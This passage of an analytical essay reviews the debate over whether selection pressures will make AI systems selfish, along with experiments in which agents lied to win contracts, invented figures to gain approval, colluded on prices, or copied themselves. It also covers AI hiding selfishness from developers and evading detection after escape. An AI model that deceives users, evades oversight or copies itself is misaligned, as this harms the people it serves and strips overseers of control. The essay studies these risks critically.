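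Humans could also offer resources instead of labour. While people control the electricity, chips and money, even a much more intelligent system has reason to trade with them. Reciprocity then lasts until people lose that control, so its failure cannot explain the loss of control. Hendrycks needs his account of firms gradually handing decisions over to AI to explain that.

In indirect reciprocity, third parties who have seen or heard about someone's help reward the helper, who has gained a good reputation. Hendrycks expects this to leave humans out as well, even though the recipient does not have to give anything back. Other AI systems might distrust an AI system that cheated humans, much as adults distrust an adult who cheats children. But they might also disregard how it treats humans, just as people rarely end friendships over how someone treats cattle.

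*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) starts from similar premises but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. If morality consists of adaptations to problems of cooperation, evolving AI systems will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. But that pressure favours cooperation with those whose help is useful, so AI systems could develop an elaborate morality among themselves that excludes humans.

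Vallstrom also suggests that extra material resources bring diminishing benefits, which would leave advanced societies with little incentive to expand. That may be true of a system's incentives, but it does not remove the selection pressure. If one lineage stops growing when it has enough and another continues, the second will eventually outnumber the first.

### Kin and group selection

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, relatedness must be greater than the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

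Hendrycks states this rule backwards, with the cost-benefit ratio greater than relatedness. Taken literally, his version implies that selection would favour altruism towards humans, since any positive ratio is greater than a relatedness of zero. The correct rule supports his conclusion, because if AI systems and humans are unrelated, kin selection cannot favour costly help between them.

His further claim that kin selection would make AI systems favour one another over humans is less secure. He says that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, but relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the trait for helping, not how similar the two are overall. Two copies of one agent can be as closely related as identical twins, while two agents from rival companies may not be related at all.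 Kin selection therefore predicts that AI systems will favour others in their own line, not that all AI systems will side with one another against humans.

Group selection can favour altruism when groups of helpers outcompete groups of selfish individuals. Hendrycks thinks that groups containing humans would eventually lose to groups of only AI systems, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its verdicts. He adds that group selection often makes animals vicious towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

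But the groups now competing over AI are mostly companies and states, which include both people and machines. Competition among them favours AI systems that work well with the people in their own group. It may also favour hostility towards the people and machines in rival groups. Group selection could set machines against humans in general only if groups made up entirely of AI systems first controlled resources and competed independently.

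Dispositions can also extend beyond the situations in which selection favoured them. People adopt stray dogs and donate money to protect gorillas, which will never help them in return. An AI system that had become helpful while humans could reward it might likewise remain helpful once they no longer could. Whether its descendants did so would depend on how many resources helping used, because continued competition would favour versions that used fewer.

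### Moral reasoning

The remaining possibility is that intelligent systems will work out that they ought to treat humans well. Hendrycks replies that safety would then depend on three assumptions: that moral truths exist and can be discovered by reason, that they are good for humans when AI systems apply them, and that the systems choose to act on them. If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 51%.

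He especially doubts that the correct morality would be good for humans. A powerful utilitarian system that tried to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings might replace humans with digital minds that produced more pleasure from the same resources. A system that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would not kill people or lie to them, but might do little to help them live well. A system could instead follow John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Such rules could protect humans, but AI systems might leave humans out of the agreement, as people usually leave out cows.

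In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) extends the worry about utilitarianism to human utilitarians. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it.

These objections undermine the idea that intelligence guarantees kindness, but AI systems could become kind in other ways. A child learns not to hit people long before studying moral philosophy, and an AI system might pick up similar habits from human writing and its developers' training. The utilitarian example also fits poorly with a prediction of selfishness, because a machine that replaced humanity to increase total pleasure would be acting from impartial concern for others, even though the results would be terrible.

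### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks applies the word "selfish" to a wide range of conduct. His examples include an AI that hides its real goals until it is powerful, one that wins people's affection by being charming or funny, one that helps to develop more capable but less understandable models, and one that takes over a person's job. He often calls systems selfish if they are altruistic towards other AI systems but not towards humans.

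This definition of selfishness is so broad that the premise that selection produces it is almost true by definition. Anything that spreads in a competitive market increases its own numbers, usually at a rival's expense, so spreadsheet programs that replaced bookkeepers would count as selfish. The conclusion that influential AI systems will be selfish is then believable but not alarming, because it covers ordinary automation. If "selfish" means that the systems deceive people or resist control, the conclusion is alarming, but it needs evidence that such behaviour helps them spread.

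Job losses do not fit the definition well, because the definition concerns the spread of information, not wellbeing. A bookkeeper replaced by software loses income but does not necessarily have fewer children. Job losses fit only if the information is something like the bookkeeper's skills, which may die out when nobody pays for them.

Hendrycks also concedes that selfishness in his sense need not involve power-seeking or even self-preservation. Elephants, for example, have evolved smaller, weaker bodies in places without predators, and an agent may sacrifice itself to save others that carry the same information. A selfish system could therefore be harmless.

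In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), the philosopher of biology Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao dispute the role of selfishness. Some of Hendrycks's own examples support their thesis. He worries that very helpful AI systems could make people as dependent as the pampered humans in the film *WALL-E*, even though the systems would only be doing what people asked.

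In another of his examples, military leaders are certain to lose a war unless they give their AI systems more autonomy, but doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of the systems. The leaders may accept that risk whether or not the systems are selfish, and a malfunction alone could then cause a catastrophe.

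## Who decides which AI systems are copied

Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Lions meet them when males that kill rivals' cubs leave more descendants, and so do dogs in a kennel whose owner breeds only those that never bite. Boudry and Friederich base their objection to Hendrycks on this gap. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, but argue that the more agents with foresight direct selection, the less reason there is to expect it to produce selfishness.

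Hendrycks had defended his argument in an appendix, pointing out that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. The philosophers agree that both kinds meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks establishes selection only in this minimal sense and then predicts the traits that blind selection tends to produce.

### Darwinian spaces

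Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* to describe how far a process is from blind selection. A Darwinian space is an imaginary space whose axes measure how closely a population resembles textbook cases of evolution. In a textbook case, individuals vary a good deal, offspring are close but imperfect copies of a few parents, changes are mostly small, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Other populations differ greatly from these cases. For example, empires grow and shrink without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses multiply without varying.

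Living things copy their DNA accurately but not perfectly. The copying initially makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce this to at most about one in ten billion in animals and plants. At that rate, about one in four copies of a genome of three billion letters, roughly the length of ours, would contain an error. Software can check every copy against the original, so copies of a model are normally identical. Almost all variation comes from people retraining the model, fine-tuning it (training it further on extra examples) or rewriting its instructions, rather than from accidents.

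Changes to AI systems are also often large, whereas natural selection mostly works through small ones, because a large random change usually breaks something. Engineers understand aerodynamics well enough to design a new wing without trying thousands of random ones. AI developers understand their systems less well, but well enough to replace an architecture or a training method between versions. Some AI development does resemble natural selection, as when a user changes a few words of a prompt and keeps whichever version works better.

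Traits pass freely between lines of AI systems. The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, notes that one AI team can immediately adopt another's published design, whereas bats will never share the wings that birds evolved. Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixing of lineages weakens selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares the same borrowing to the way bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated strains rather than through their own mutations. Bacteria still evolve very effectively despite this exchange, so extensive sharing between AI systems offers little reassurance. Sharing makes lineages less distinct, but it could also help a trait that lets a system evade control spread faster.

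Luck and circumstance also affect which AI systems are copied. If a model spreads because its maker owns a popular search engine, its own traits contribute little to its success, so selection on those traits is weak.

Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to direction. People can direct which variants appear and which ones multiply, and the two philosophers consider control over multiplication more important. Plant breeding supports their view. Breeders sometimes irradiate crops to cause random mutations, but they still grow only the plants they like.

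Today people control most of both, although AI systems do a growing share of the design work. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. By the philosophers' standard, even the lineages in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* would be directed where it matters most, because people allocate computing power to them.

Selection directed by many separate agents is harder to place on the axis. Every buyer and developer in a market can choose carefully and still help produce a result none of them wanted, just as a fishery can collapse when each boat takes a sensible catch. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this problem but reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition. But if individual foresight sometimes fails to prevent such results, knowing that intelligent people make each choice is not enough to determine what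 the whole process favours. It also matters whether the people choosing bear any resulting harm.

### Dogs and their breeders

Biologists usually judge whether an animal is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich classify current AI systems as domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Training may include automated rounds of variation and selection, but people set these up and can stop them.

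Breeding has often produced the opposite of selfishness. Owners of many kinds of dog wanted meek, obedient animals, so they killed dogs that attacked people or kept those dogs from mating. If developers treat deceitful or domineering AI systems the same way, those traits will lower a system's fitness, however fiercely developers compete.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, as the philosophers who draw the analogy point out. Some breeders want aggressive animals, and the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to its owner. An army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would completely control their reproduction, so those systems would be domesticated in the technical sense. Breeders also select for traits they can observe, and can miss others. Potato growers, for example, have repeatedly produced poisonous varieties by accident when a dormant gene became active again.

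In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control, because such species have emerged from a wider range of relationships with people. Boudry and Friederich can still define domestication by control of reproduction, but if some species became tame without that control, tameness is weaker evidence of what it achieves.

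### What machine learning selects

Drexler takes the contrast with wild animals further. Evolution selects whole organisms by whether they survive and reproduce, so every mental capacity an animal has goes back to something that helped its ancestors leave descendants. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures, training procedures and datasets. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a model's errors, and researchers keep the architectures and procedures that yield useful models. A system's own persistence doesn't count towards its score at any of these levels. A single product may also consist of dozens of models that run for one task and then shut down, so there is no lasting individual that could protect its own survival.

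This is a good argument against assuming that any sufficiently intelligent machine will want to live. It is weaker against selection arguments, because persistence was nobody's objective in nature either. A gene spreads if its effects happen to get it copied. Similarly, in the commercial market, an AI product's behaviour influences how widely people use it and build on it, since companies keep the models that customers come back to.

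Drexler accepts that this kind of selection occurs. He likens it to the breeding of domestic animals, whose prized traits would handicap them in the wild, and expects it to favour systems that please people. He finds this alarming in its own right. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement have contributed to addiction and polarisation by doing what their owners selected them to do.

He denies that selfish AI is the default, but in a footnote he lists ways self-preserving behaviour might still arise, including imitation of human writing and economic pressure on AI systems and companies. He calls these risks contingent because they come from particular conditions and design choices that people could change.

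### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems.

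Their best evidence comes from artificial worlds. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, without any goals set by humans. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites soon evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved that exploited the first ones, all without any of the programs understanding anything. The biologists also cite the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of far more intelligent mammals, to show that evolved systems could be dangerous long before they matched human intelligence.

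Tierra shows what happens once programs can reproduce freely, but not whether AI development is heading that way. The biologists see signs that it is in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people chose the tests. An agent's chance of producing offspring depends mainly on how well it scores on two sets of programming problems, so people still set the standard for what survives. He condensed this and other objections into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the journal published in July with a reply from the three scientists.

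Boudry has the stronger argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system automates much of the search for variants, but automation alone does not remove the breeder. The dispute over open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, is closer. Müller and colleagues argue that where copying is easy and hobbyists, platforms and competitors all do their own selecting, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way, as when thousands of farmers produced medieval crops without a central plan. Boudry adds that having many breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one type.

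That holds only as far as their tastes differ. Advertisers, fraudsters and teenagers want different things from a model, but each may prefer one that ignores its maker's restrictions, and then their separate choices favor the same trait. The biologists note that a company can select for docility and still lose it later, when platforms select for engagement or evasion of filters and adversaries select for offensive capability. Boudry accepts that this may happen, but he classes it with cigarettes, which tobacco companies made addictive for profit, so no blind process is needed to explain the harm.

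By this point the two sides disagree partly about terminology. A model that a criminal has bred to evade filters counts as domesticated by Boudry's test, but it harms its victims just as much. The classification is still useful in practice because it draws attention to a person who could be stopped or sued, while in an ecosystem there might be no such person.

The two sides also interpret fast, directed change differently. Boudry and Friederich argue that deliberate redesign makes evolution less Darwinian and therefore less worrying. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", because AI systems could inherit learned improvements and redesign themselves without waiting for lucky mutations. These views are compatible, because foresight makes a lineage better at reaching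 whatever its selectors reward, which is reassuring only if they reward the right things.

### Is selecting on behaviour enough?

The biologists' main objection to the dog analogy is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other animals. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but the more developers improve the cognitive ability of AI systems, the smaller people's advantage over those systems becomes.

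Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now beat every grandmaster but are as easy to switch off as ever. But a chess program, like a cow bred for milk, cannot use the trait it was selected for to influence the people who choose its successor. An agent with more general intelligence, which writes software and argues persuasively, might be able to. The example does support the narrower point that a system can be highly capable without wanting to resist control. Such a system could remain easy to control, while one that did resist would be harder to control the more capable it was.

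In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by phenotype, and that they shaped dogs for millennia without any knowledge of genetics.

The breeders' record shows that selection on behaviour can make animals tame on the whole, but it is much weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose an AI system has a fault that appears once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests would have a 99% chance of missing it, yet a service that handles ten million requests a day would encounter it about ten times a day. Every copy of the model would also have the fault, whereas a dog that bites without warning is a single animal. Ten failures a day would be tolerable in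 a system that recommends restaurants, but not in one that sends instructions to a power grid.

### Whether deception needs a stake

Boudry also denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else has no intentions, but the genes behind the pattern become more common when the pattern fools predators. By contrast, according to Boudry, the future spread of a language model in use does not depend on whether it fools anyone. Models learned from human writing how deceivers talk, and they produce such talk where the context suggests it, just as they produce declarations of love in a romance.

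Müller and colleagues think it does not matter whether deception evolved or emerged from training. Either way, it gives a system leverage over people, which could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They are surely right about the immediate danger, because a person who transfers money in response to a false message loses it whether or not the sender had a stake in the outcome.

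Selection, however, will increase deception over generations only if successful deceivers leave more copies. Boudry thinks the opposite happens, because AI companies retrain models that they catch deceiving. But he is too quick to say that nothing depends on whether the deception succeeds. If users favour a model that flatters them with falsehoods, and its maker uses their ratings to build the next version, then fooling people helps that behaviour spread, just as deception helps the moth's genes spread, even if nobody intends it.

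A capable AI system might also work out what its breeders are selecting for and hide any selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this comes close to circularity, since the system must already be selfish to have a reason for hiding it. The scenario therefore can't explain how selfishness first arises. But selfish behaviour could have another source, such as the human writing that models imitate, and concealment would then explain why breeding failed to remove it. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a system could cause a catastrophe, but they would attribute it to natural selection only if the selfishness had built up gradually over many generations while developers failed to counter it.

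### The evidence on autonomous copying

Boudry shares the biologists' fear of AI systems that copy themselves and compete without supervision, and he supports a ban on releasing them, but he thinks such systems are further off than the biologists do. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper conceded that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that humans still provide the maintenance AI depends on. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting and models had exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. The two statements are consistent if full self-replication means keeping a line of copies going without human support, which is much harder than making a copy in a test.

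In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto small devices. Such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", the company said (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). Reuters reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Critics objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026).

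These results make it hard to treat autonomous copying as a remote possibility, but they do not yet show an ecosystem of AI systems that copy themselves. The tests were simplified, so they do not establish how often a system would succeed against working defences, or how long its copies would last once people started looking for them.

Evolution also requires more than copying. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and self-spreading programs are indeed decades old. Most computer viruses have never evolved, because their copies are identical. An AI model that spread in exact copies could likewise do a great deal of damage, and could tie up computing power and electricity that people need, without becoming any more selfish. Evolution would begin if the copies differed in ways they passed on and some of those differences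 helped them spread. A model that could retrain itself or rewrite its own instructions might produce such differences, so the step from copying to evolving may be shorter for AI than for viruses. None of the experiments shows a population taking that step outside human control.

The terms of the debate make it hard to measure progress towards an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) find the breeder and ecosystem categories useful but too vague to govern with. They want a reproducible way to decide when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls, and they would assess the whole system around a model as well as the model. Without a test like this, Boudry can say that a system is still domesticated while the biologists, describing the same facts, say that it is edging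 towards the wild.

Müller and colleagues think regulators should act before the uncertainty is resolved. They appeal to the precautionary principle and argue that, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should be based on the worst case within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that excessive caution can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear energy that prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He does allow for special treatment of catastrophic, irreversible risks. This part of the disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty, and neither position is evidence about how likely an ecosystem scenario is.

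### What would happen after an escape

Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral, through an accident or somebody's malice, but he doubts this would end in disaster. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been adapting to each other for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The biologists draw a different lesson from the same kind of history. They stress that any imperfect attempt at control selects most strongly for the ability to evade it.

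A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a million self-copying systems double in number every week, and defenders then remove 60% of them, so the population shrinks by a fifth each week. Suppose also that one system has a variation that helps it evade detection, so defenders remove only 40% of its kind, and its line grows by a fifth each week. After 35 weeks only about 1,000 systems are left, but nearly 600 of them are the elusive kind, and the total is about to start rising. If defenders learn during those months to remove 55% of the elusive systems each week, that line shrinks too. The outcome depends on whether defenders adapt faster than new variants appear. The record of computer viruses is weak evidence about that, because most viruses do not vary at all.

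A parasite that wipes out its hosts usually dies with them, so most surviving parasites are ones that did not. Feral AI would face a similar check as long as it depended on people to run power stations and replace broken machines. If it no longer needed them, the comparison with parasites would fit less well, and a closer precedent might be the April paper's example of cyanobacteria, which flourished even as they filled the ancient atmosphere with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life around them.

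A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out, however, that feral dogs descend from tame ones and are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep the behavior they were trained to have, at least until variants that had lost it displaced the rest by copying themselves faster.

Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems might plan their own successors and so never undergo blind evolution. But these systems would choose successors by their own criteria, which need not include human welfare, and competition for the same computers would still favour the lineages that planned for growth.

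## Experiments on AI systems selected for success or approval

Researchers have built small markets and contests to see which behaviour success encourages in AI systems, but nobody has yet watched such systems compete freely for generations. In some experiments, losing agents disappear and the experimenters copy the winners, which is selection among variants. In others, a model trains on what an audience preferred, or an agent rewrites its own instructions after a contest.

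### Cheap answers and wrong answers

The cleanest test of selection so far is the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own system prompt. In every round, they multiplied two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracted one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, they were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but they paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt altered from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Each version was run ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

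Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors brought fines. When only tokens cost money, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160.

The payment rules explain why the populations changed so quickly. Under fines, an agent needs 80% accuracy to break even. One that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units a round and goes bankrupt after about five rounds. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent was still using well over 100 at the end, so answers might have become even shorter if the experiment had continued.

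Selection for short answers in the token market also lowered accuracy, because the two traits were linked, even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. Without a calculator, a language model does long multiplication much as a person does, by writing out the steps, and it mostly guesses if it skips them. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. Prompts from the last rounds of the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

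Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no money to check for bias in the prompt rewriting. In each round, two random agents dropped out, and random members of the population supplied the prompts for their replacements. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it is large enough to matter. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to add advice to work carefully, which in the Price equation would be a copying term that raises accuracy. If the tendency is real, about half of the improvement under fines could have happened without selection. In the token market, selection would have had to overcome the same tendency, so its effect would be larger than the observed fall from 37% to 10%.

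The family trees are further evidence of selection. About two agents dropped out per round in both the token market and the neutral condition, but in eight of the ten token runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs.

No agent could have schemed to cause this, since none knew the payment rule, received feedback or had memory. The model that rewrote their prompts did not know the rules either. Accuracy collapsed because of which prompts survived, so questioning an agent about its motives would not have revealed the cause.

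The experiment shows that a market can breed a harmful trait that no one is paying for, much as potato growers have accidentally bred poisonous varieties. But the result depended on customers who paid for any answer and a task in which short answers were usually wrong. With a calculator, an agent could have given short, correct answers, and the correlation between brevity and error would have largely disappeared.

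Customers who checked the answers could also have reversed the result. By the end, the agents bred for accuracy used an average of 443 tokens and were wrong 6% of the time, while the agents bred for brevity used 160 and were wrong 90% of the time. If the token market had also fined errors, any fine above the price of about 340 tokens would have made the accurate agents cheaper on those averages. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test such a market, and some intermediate type might have beaten both.

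The study's conditions most closely match real-world work where computing costs appear on every bill and nobody checks the output, such as summaries of documents that the client will never read. The study used one model and one kind of task, and its agents did not trade or communicate. The trait that spread was carelessness, which is very different from the deception and power-seeking that writers on AI risk fear most.

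### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Unlike the arithmetic agents, the agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying and colleagues, March 2026) had someone to deceive. In each of the paper's 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. The bidders have private profiles that state their real skills, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by the model GPT-4o, sees only what they say. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs ten days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully offer what the client wants.

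After a session, the agent reflects on how it went and rewrites its own instructions. Despite the paper's title, this self-revision happens only once.

Most of the deception was there before any revision. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, compared with 90% to 98% after the revision. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok-4. The agents also won more contracts, with win rates rising from 2–10% to 20–48%.

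These win rates are hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. But in the single-round contests used as the baseline, the reported rates add up to no more than 12% for any model. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise reflects better bidding, let alone more effective lying.

Unlike the arithmetic agents, these bidders could plan around what they were competing for. When they revised their instructions without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose deception 80% of the time and Qwen3-Max 60%. The agents also recognised all the deception that a separate auditing model found in their statements. A company might catch this kind of deceit by reading its agents' reflections, but an arithmetic agent's reasoning would not have shown why its prompt had survived.

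Ying and colleagues also tested a variant with honest guidance, in which they told agents to win by being the best option and warned them that getting caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. They ran it with three models on ten scenarios, and Gemini won every contest. This result fits poorly with the paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins".

Even with honest guidance, the agents still lied in about 40% of turns, compared with 82% for Gemini after unguided revision. But Gemini and Kimi now told more than five distinct falsehoods per session, up from fewer than four. The paper interprets this increase as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, even though it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The basic instructions in this part of the study also expressly allowed the agents to misrepresent themselves, which contradicted the guidance. The variant does not show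 how a consistently honest bidder would have done.

The researchers next took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. When encouraged to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won every time. With honest guidance, Qwen won 67% of contests. Deception transferred better to new situations, but Qwen's win rate with honest guidance was still about three times the best result of any unrevised agent.

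The paper goes further and calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. Biologists use this term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted it. To test this claim, the researchers would have had to place a few honest bidders among many liars and see whose instructions spread over several rounds.

They would also have needed contests in which bidders faced the consequences of their promises. Here each contest ended when the client chose a bidder. Nobody had to build the online shop, so a bidder that promised it in 14 days but needed 21 never missed the launch, lost a payment or received a bad review. The results are most relevant to one-off sales in which the buyer cannot check what the seller says, and are a poor guide to how suppliers behave when they depend on repeat business.

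### Models trained on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou changed the models themselves instead of their instructions. They had two small open-weights models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two drafts, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with short biographies, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the draft that most of the simulated people chose. In a variant of the method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

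This is training on a reward. The two drafts competed, but the same model wrote both, and no model was deleted or copied because of the result.

The table shows the results for models that also learned from comments. A model that only matched the untrained model would score 50% in the third column. The last column gives the share of texts, before and after training, in which GPT-4o judged each fault to be present.

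| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Faults before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language: 26.7% to 29.9%; invented figures: 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist language: 23.0% to 25.0%; invented figures: 5.1% to 6.4% |
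| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Most of the faults became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay faithful to their sources. But the increases are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that the trained model beat an even split by 6.3 percentage points. The second is a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures likewise combine results from different models.

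The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with invented figures nearly tripled. Llama's posts also became more popular, yet fewer of them contained invented figures. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Popularity and falsehood could therefore rise together or separately. As with short answers and errors, the correlation depends on the model and the task, so a company cannot assume it will be the same for the next model.

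The measures are also crude. The judge counted a figure as invented if it was not in the source. One such post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, an error that may not have gained the post any votes. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, classes behaviour as deceptive if it creates false beliefs and leads people to act to the system's benefit, whatever the system intends. It classes unfaithful content without that benefit as hallucination. Researchers could test whether the invented figures were deception or hallucination by showing people the same post with and without the figure and comparing the votes.

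El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The models again gained approval, mostly by larger margins, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose by nearly a fifth on average. The frequency of invented figures in election speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

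El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained originals, but did not include a neutral condition like the one in the arithmetic market. Training a model on randomly chosen drafts would have shown how many of the new faults came from the training itself and how many from the audience's preferences.

The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to real people. Human raters preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the simulated result. The harms are less certain to carry over if models are trained on real customers' choices, because customers can look things up and return a product that is not as described. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

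Suppliers can also refuse to take part. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election speeches, although it allowed them to train the model for sales and social media.

The paper warns of a race to the bottom, in which one seller's exaggerations would lead others to exaggerate more, over many rounds. The experiment did not test this, because each model trained on choices between its own drafts and no rival responded.

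### Sellers that avoid a price war

Rival sellers can often earn more by competing less hard. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied two agents running on GPT-5.2, each setting the price of one product over 30 periods. They could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. A separate model used the records from four such markets to rewrite a page of general advice that both agents shared. It did this three times, under instructions not to name specific prices or pass secret messages.

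Tian compared the results with two standard benchmarks: the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge. The agents were already charging more than the competitive price before the other model advised them. Three rounds of rewriting did not significantly change their total profit, but each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and prices became steadier. The advice now included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, avoiding identical prices and following the rival when it raised its price. Similar behaviour appeared in four new markets.

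Total profit hardly changed, so the advice seems mainly to have helped the sellers divide it more evenly. Customers may have paid little more than before. The sellers' behaviour before the advice may be more worrying, because it suggests that ordinary instructions to maximise profit can be enough to keep prices above the competitive level.

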